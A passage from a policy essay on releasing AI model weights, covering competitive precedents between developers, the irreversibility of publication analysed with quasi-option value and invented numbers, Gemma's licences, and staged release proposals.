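4. Google considers publishing a model that scores 80. Under its Framework, it can argue that a similarly capable model with removable safeguards is already public, so the added risk is low.
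5. Any model that scores below 80 is now L1 for DeepSeek.

Google's closed launch has made it easier for DeepSeek to publish its weights, which has in turn made it easier for Google to do the same. Only DeepSeek had to decide whether a model at 80 was safe to download, and it need not publish the red-line analysis in which it did so. If that analysis was wrong, every later decision repeats the error. Unlike the accumulation of small increases, this requires only one mistaken release to lower the standard for everyone.

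GLM-5.3 may already have set such a precedent for cyber ability. If it exceeds Google's cyber threshold, Google could cite it in support of releasing the weights of a model with similar ability. The precedent would cover only models no more useful to attackers than GLM-5.3, and would not apply to biology or manipulation.

Developers could weaken this cycle by considering only competitors' models that anyone can already download, and by testing those models themselves before citing them to justify a release. They could also agree that whoever first releases a model at a new capability level must publish a safety analysis, since other developers will cite that release to justify their own.

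### What restraint can achieve

One reply to the objection is that withholding weights gives defenders time. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared. Someone still has to repair those flaws, and users have to install the repairs. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day. Z.ai gave its partners two weeks, enough for some urgent repairs but little else.

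Closed developers can shorten their lead over open developers by being careful. 观察者网 reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to work on its safeguards. If open developers kept going at full speed, a two-month pause could use up a large part of a four-to-seven-month lead. This gives Google a reason to want open developers to slow down too, but not to give up its own precautions.

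A second reply is that restraint may set a norm, and there is some sign of one. Besides DeepSeek's policy and Z.ai's delay, Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their most advanced models because of the risks of open release. But nobody has shown that these companies were following Google. DeepSeek took its red lines from a Chinese framework, and all four companies may have been responding to the same evidence of danger or to pressure from their own government.

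How much a norm could achieve depends on how many developers are able to publish. If *n* developers each have a probability *q* of publishing a dangerous model in a given year, and they decide independently, then

chance that nobody publishes = (1 − *q*)^*n*

If ten developers each have a 20% probability of publishing, the chance that none of them does is about 11%. If one of them firmly decides not to publish, that chance rises only to 13%, which is largely consistent with the objection. If a shared norm lowers every developer's probability to 5%, it rises to 60%. With only two capable developers at 20% each, one company's decision not to publish raises the chance by itself from 64% to 80%.

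The numbers are invented, and developers' decisions are not independent, because one release makes the next easier to justify. This strengthens the case for a leading company to withhold its weights, since few rivals could release a model with the same ability and withholding avoids setting a precedent for those behind it. Once ten companies can build the model, one company's restraint achieves very little without an agreement or a law.

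Withholding weights also avoids helping rivals catch up. A developer that downloads a leading model can skip the expensive first stage of training and spend its money on improvements. It can also study how the model works and generate training data with no limits on access. Z.ai and DeepSeek have come within months of the leaders without Google's flagship weights, so they might gain only a little time. A less advanced group would gain much more, and its joining the leaders would make any future agreement harder to keep.

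Withholding the weights of models above its thresholds will lose Google some influence, but more with some users than others. Google can keep publishing Gemma models below the thresholds, and people who want an offline translator or a private assistant for medical notes will lose little. Programmers are more likely to switch to competitors' models. Finding and fixing faults in code takes similar skills to attacking it, so if the best open coding models are above Google's cyber threshold, a Gemma model that stays below it will probably be worse at programming.

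## What follows from the fact that a release cannot be recalled

A developer can withhold a model's weights now and publish them later, but it cannot get them back once they are published. Whether this is a good reason to wait depends on what the developer would learn in the meantime and whether someone else will release a similar model anyway.

### What can and cannot be undone

In 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

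Advance notice makes removal even harder. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models made to recreate the likeness of real people. It gave uploaders a short time before the models disappeared. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised an archiving effort and that more than 5,000 of the models ended up on Hugging Face.

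Delisting a model is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere or get one from somebody who kept it. Someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to be a casual user, so delisting probably does more against everyday abuse than against severe harm.

In 2025, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Gemma made a false claim about the US senator Marsha Blackburn. Developers could still reach the model through their own software, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). In her published reply, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn objected that the withdrawal did not solve the problem because more than 200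 million people had already downloaded Gemma. That figure probably counts downloads rather than people, but her objection holds for any number of copies.

| Action after release | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A hosting site removes the model | Easy downloads from that site | Copies on other sites and private computers |
| The developer enforces its licence | Use by a firm it can identify and sue | Anonymous users, and any use the licence permits |
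| A regulator bans sales | Commercial products built on the model | Private use, and use in other countries |
| The developer publishes a corrected version | The flaw, for people who install the new version | The flaw, for everyone who keeps the old one |

Hosting sites could find re-uploaded copies more easily if developers marked the weights with a hidden pattern. Researchers are also working on ways to tell whether one model descends from another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both techniques but says that making them withstand changes to the model is an open problem.

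If incidents lead Google to revise a model's risk assessment, it can tighten a closed model's filters the same day. For published weights, the revision can only affect the next release.

### What Gemma's licences allow

The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the models before Gemma 4, appear on paper to give Google a partial means of recall. Users must follow the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which bans dangerous, illegal and malicious activities and which Google may change. If a user breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy of the model and of anything derived from it. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the recipient. Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms.

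In practice these powers are weak. Google cannot remotely switch off a file of weights, so the right to act remotely matters mainly where a company offers the model as an online service. To enforce the rest, Google has to identify who is breaking the terms and take them to court in California. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

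The terms also gave Google no right to recall a model if it turned out to be dangerous. Google could end the agreement only with users who had broken it, so it could not make anyone else delete their copies. The original terms of February 2024 came slightly closer, because they required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. The programmer Willison (2024) disliked this clause, since one reason to run a model yourself is to keep updates from breaking prompts you have tested. By April 2026 the terms no longer included this requirement.

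Google released Gemma 4 under a standard open-source licence, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004). It gives everyone perpetual, irrevocable permission to copy, change and distribute the work. Distributors must include the licence, keep the attribution notices and mark the files they have changed, and users lose the patent rights it grants if they sue over patents in the work. The licence doesn't restrict what people use the model for, so Google has given up its contractual right to forbid particular uses, demand deletion after misuse, or make distributors pass restrictions on.

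This gives up very little protection against severe harm, because a contract will not deter someone willing to build a weapon. Google has lost more leverage over companies it can identify, such as one that sells a harassment tool based on Gemma, though laws against harassment still apply to them. In exchange, businesses get certainty. Google says they can now build on Gemma without navigating prescriptive terms of service. They can rely on this because Google cannot reverse the decision.

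### The value of keeping the choice open

Economists worked out how to reason about irreversible choices in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied decisions about developing natural land, and Claude Henry published on the same idea that year. OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a government deciding whether to clear a forest for farmland. If the government preserves the forest this year, it can still clear it next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth, but it cannot restore the forest after clearing it. The value of keeping a choice open while learning more is a kind of option value, which economists call "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from a related concept.

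Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publication brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it also causes harm worth 80 in each period it is public. The developer will find out by the end of the first period whether it is dangerous. Expected harm is 8 per period (0.1 × 80), so publication has an expected net benefit of 2 per period.

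| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no recall | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 4 |
| Wait, then publish only if the model is safe | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Publish now, and recall the model if it is dangerous | 10 − 8 = 2 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 11 |

The developer would do better to wait, even though the benefits of publishing now exceed the expected harm and a developer that checked only this would go ahead. Waiting gives up the first period's average gain of 2, but it removes a 10% chance of a net loss of 70 in the second period. Removing that risk is worth 7, so waiting comes out 5 ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat this 7 as a kind of tax that decision-makers should count against an irreversible step if they have ignored the chance to learn. They also stress that the step may still be worth taking after the tax.

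With these benefits and harms, irreversibility changes the decision only if the chance of danger is between about 7% and 12.5%. Below 7%, the developer should publish at once, because waiting would lose more benefit than the harm it would avoid on average. Above 12.5%, publishing now does more harm than good on average, so the developer should hold back even if it expects to learn nothing by waiting. Irreversibility therefore matters most for models near a capability threshold and adds little to the case against publishing a plainly dangerous one.

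Option value also counts against a permanent ban. Even if the chance of danger is 20%, waiting and then publishing the model only if it proves safe is worth 8, while never publishing is worth 0.

Few people have measured how much option value matters in real decisions, so its importance is uncertain. OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions, such as how much the forest was worth to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. The same may be true of releasing weights. A developer that misjudges the chance of danger by a factor of five will probably make a worse mistake than one that ignores option value.

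Recall has the highest value in the table, 11, but released weights cannot be recalled, and even if they could, recall would be worth less than 11. Recalling a model would prevent later harm but could not reverse deaths in the first period. People would also be reluctant to build on a model that its developer could take away. If that lowered the benefits from 10 to 8.5 per period, the total would fall to about 8, less than the value of waiting.

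### When waiting does not help

The example assumes that the developer finds out for certain whether the model is dangerous. Suppose instead that the developer's research would detect only some dangerous models and would never flag a safe one. Waiting is then better than publishing immediately only if the research would detect more than about 29% of dangerous models. If it would detect none, the developer publishes the same model later, which is worth 2 instead of 4.

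A pause before release is therefore valuable only if somebody uses it to learn more about the model's risks. The developer could repeat its worst-case tests with better tools, run a trial with novices, or study how criminals use comparable open models. If it only waits for the controversy to die down, it loses the benefits of release and gains nothing.

Now suppose that a rival will publish an equally capable model in the second period whatever happens, and that a second such model adds neither benefit nor harm. The second period is then worth 2 on average whether or not the developer waits. The first period is worth 2 if the developer publishes now and nothing if it waits, so publishing now is better, by 4 to 2. Irreversibility therefore favours delay only if the developer learns something by waiting and the harm would not happen anyway.

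A developer should hesitate to rely on this exception. Publishing becomes the better choice only if the rival's release is more than about 71% likely, and the developer's own decision may affect that likelihood. A developer that waits and finds a danger can also warn the rival.

Waiting can be worthwhile even when the rival is certain to publish, because defenders may be able to prepare. If a period of restricted access would reduce the second period's harm from 80 to less than 60, and defenders would prepare less effectively once attackers also had the model, the developer should wait.

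### Whether old weights stay dangerous

The danger from published weights may fade even if the weights last indefinitely, because programmers repair the flaws that a model can find and better models replace it. In the example, publishing now would be better than waiting if improved defences would reduce the harm from 80 in the first period to less than 30 in the second.

The idea that a released model becomes less dangerous with age is more plausible for cyberattack than for biology. An old model's knowledge of a software flaw is useless once a computer's owner has installed the patch. Methods for growing a virus don't go out of date like that, and people can keep improving old weights with new tools and data. Newer open models make older ones less important, but only by giving attackers something better.

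Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that governments would correct the mistake, because societies hate to prepare for threats but react strongly, even excessively, after the first attack. It argues that AI would double bioterrorists' effectiveness before multiplying it a thousandfold, and that most bioterrorists are incompetent, since the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. On this argument, the first deaths from a small AI-assisted attack would lead governments to ban open weights long before anyone could wipe out a town.

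But a ban would stop only new releases, and everyone who had downloaded earlier models would still have them. The warning therefore has to come while the most capable public model is still fairly weak. The post concedes that attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no attempt in time. If attacks happened at random, about once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in a given year would be only about 18%. The post predicts that AI will make attacks more frequent and more deadly, and that hacking alone will be enough to make governments act. That is possible, but the hacking could come after the release of a model that is dangerous in biology, and a ban could not recall that model.

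### The lasting costs of withholding

A developer can reverse a decision to withhold weights, but it cannot always reverse the effects of the delay. The OECD describes a similar problem with climate policy. A government that delays cutting emissions avoids spending money it could never recover, but the warming that happens in the meantime may also be irreversible. Counting only one of these losses would bias the decision.

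The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can eliminate an opportunity as well as postpone a benefit. For example, outside researchers with access to a model's weights today might find a weakness in its design. If they got the weights a year later, the developer might already have built its next two models on the same design, and the discovery would be much harder to act on.

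The more serious concern is who holds power over AI. Thinking Machines Lab warns that without strong open models, expertise in training and running AI could concentrate in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand, adapt or govern the technology. Astral Codex Ten, which is neutral about open weights overall, argues that only a downloaded model can truly belong to its user, and that this could matter a great deal if much of life comes to depend on AI.

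In the example, waiting remains the better choice as long as the lasting harm it causes is below 5, or half of one period's benefits. A single delay of a few months is unlikely to cause that much harm, especially while developers keep publishing models below the thresholds. Withholding every leading model for ten years might, because the companies that controlled those models could gain customers, data and political influence that they would keep even if they published the weights afterwards. Developers should therefore set a date for reviewing each decision to withhold, or a series of temporary delays could become permanent without anyone deciding on it.

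OpenAI's GPT-2 shows that a restrictive release policy can outlast the danger posed by a model. OpenAI withheld the full model in 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it later that year. GPT-2 is now far too weak for anyone to worry about. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the decision to withhold it as an early sign of the company's retreat from fully open releases, and OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025. The delay probably didn't cause the change of policy by itself, since OpenAI also had commercial reasons to sell access to its models.

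### Releasing in stages

So far the example has assumed that learning happens while the model is private. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish this from cases where people can learn only by going ahead. An oil company, for example, may have to drill to find out whether an offshore field contains enough oil to be worth extracting. That strengthens the case for some drilling, but a few exploratory wells may be enough.

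A developer cannot publish weights to the world on a small scale to learn about the risks before committing to a full release. A closed service can partly serve that purpose. Suppose that in the first period a closed service provides benefits of 6 instead of 10, and that its safeguards reduce the harm from a dangerous model from 80 to 20. The first period is then worth 4 (6 − 0.1 × 20). If the developer learns as much as before and publishes only a safe model, the total is 13, compared with 9 for keeping the model entirely private.

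Thinking Machines Lab proposes this kind of staged release. It would start by giving a limited group access to the model, then open a monitored service to the public, and perhaps eventually publish the weights, with hosted fine-tuning in between. The company says hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness, though it has a commercial interest in this stage because it sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Selected researchers could also examine the weights directly under controlled conditions.

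The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step or what should stop the process. The last column below gives one possible set of conditions.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | Evidence that could justify going further |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for selected defenders | Which flaws the model can find, and how long repairs take | Software owners have repaired the worst flaws, and most users have installed the repairs |
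| Monitored public service | How people try to misuse the model, and how often | Serious attempts are rare, and those that got past the safeguards gained no material help |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Whether customers' training brings out dangerous abilities | The altered models stay below the capability thresholds |
| Supervised access to the weights | The most that skilled people can get from the model by changing it | Independent teams cannot reach a threshold, and there is a margin for later improvements |

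Some stages also help to build defences. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into models that check content against a safety policy.

Moving from a closed stage to public weights requires different evidence from the earlier steps. A low rate of misuse on a monitored service may only mean that the monitoring works, or that malicious users are waiting for a version they can run in private. The decision to publish should therefore rest mainly on tests of the model without its safeguards. A model above a threshold will fail those tests however many stages it has been through. Staging can lead to its publication only if circumstances change, for instance if defenders fix enough software that the model's hacking skills are no longer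 so dangerous. Defences against biological weapons take longer to develop, so a model above the threshold for those might have to stay closed for years.

Özcan and colleagues favour a similar system, in which developers could release models more openly by demonstrating safety. Most models would remain open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. They compare this with dbGaP and UK Biobank, which share sensitive genetic and medical data with approved scientists.

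Letting approved researchers download the weights is riskier than it sounds, because a leaked copy is as hard to recall as a published one. If 100 laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers experiment on a model without direct access to its weights. Sandboxes are safer, but they rule out some research, and the developer has to pay to run and supervise them.

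Staged release also takes time. Thinking Machines Lab says the stages must move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to remain relevant, but a developer that rushes them will learn less from each. The company does not treat open weights as the automatic last step, so a model could stay at an earlier stage indefinitely. A developer that adopts this approach should announce in advance what results would make it stop. Once it has promised the weights, customers and investors will expect them, and their expectations will press it to treat ambiguous evidence as grounds for release.
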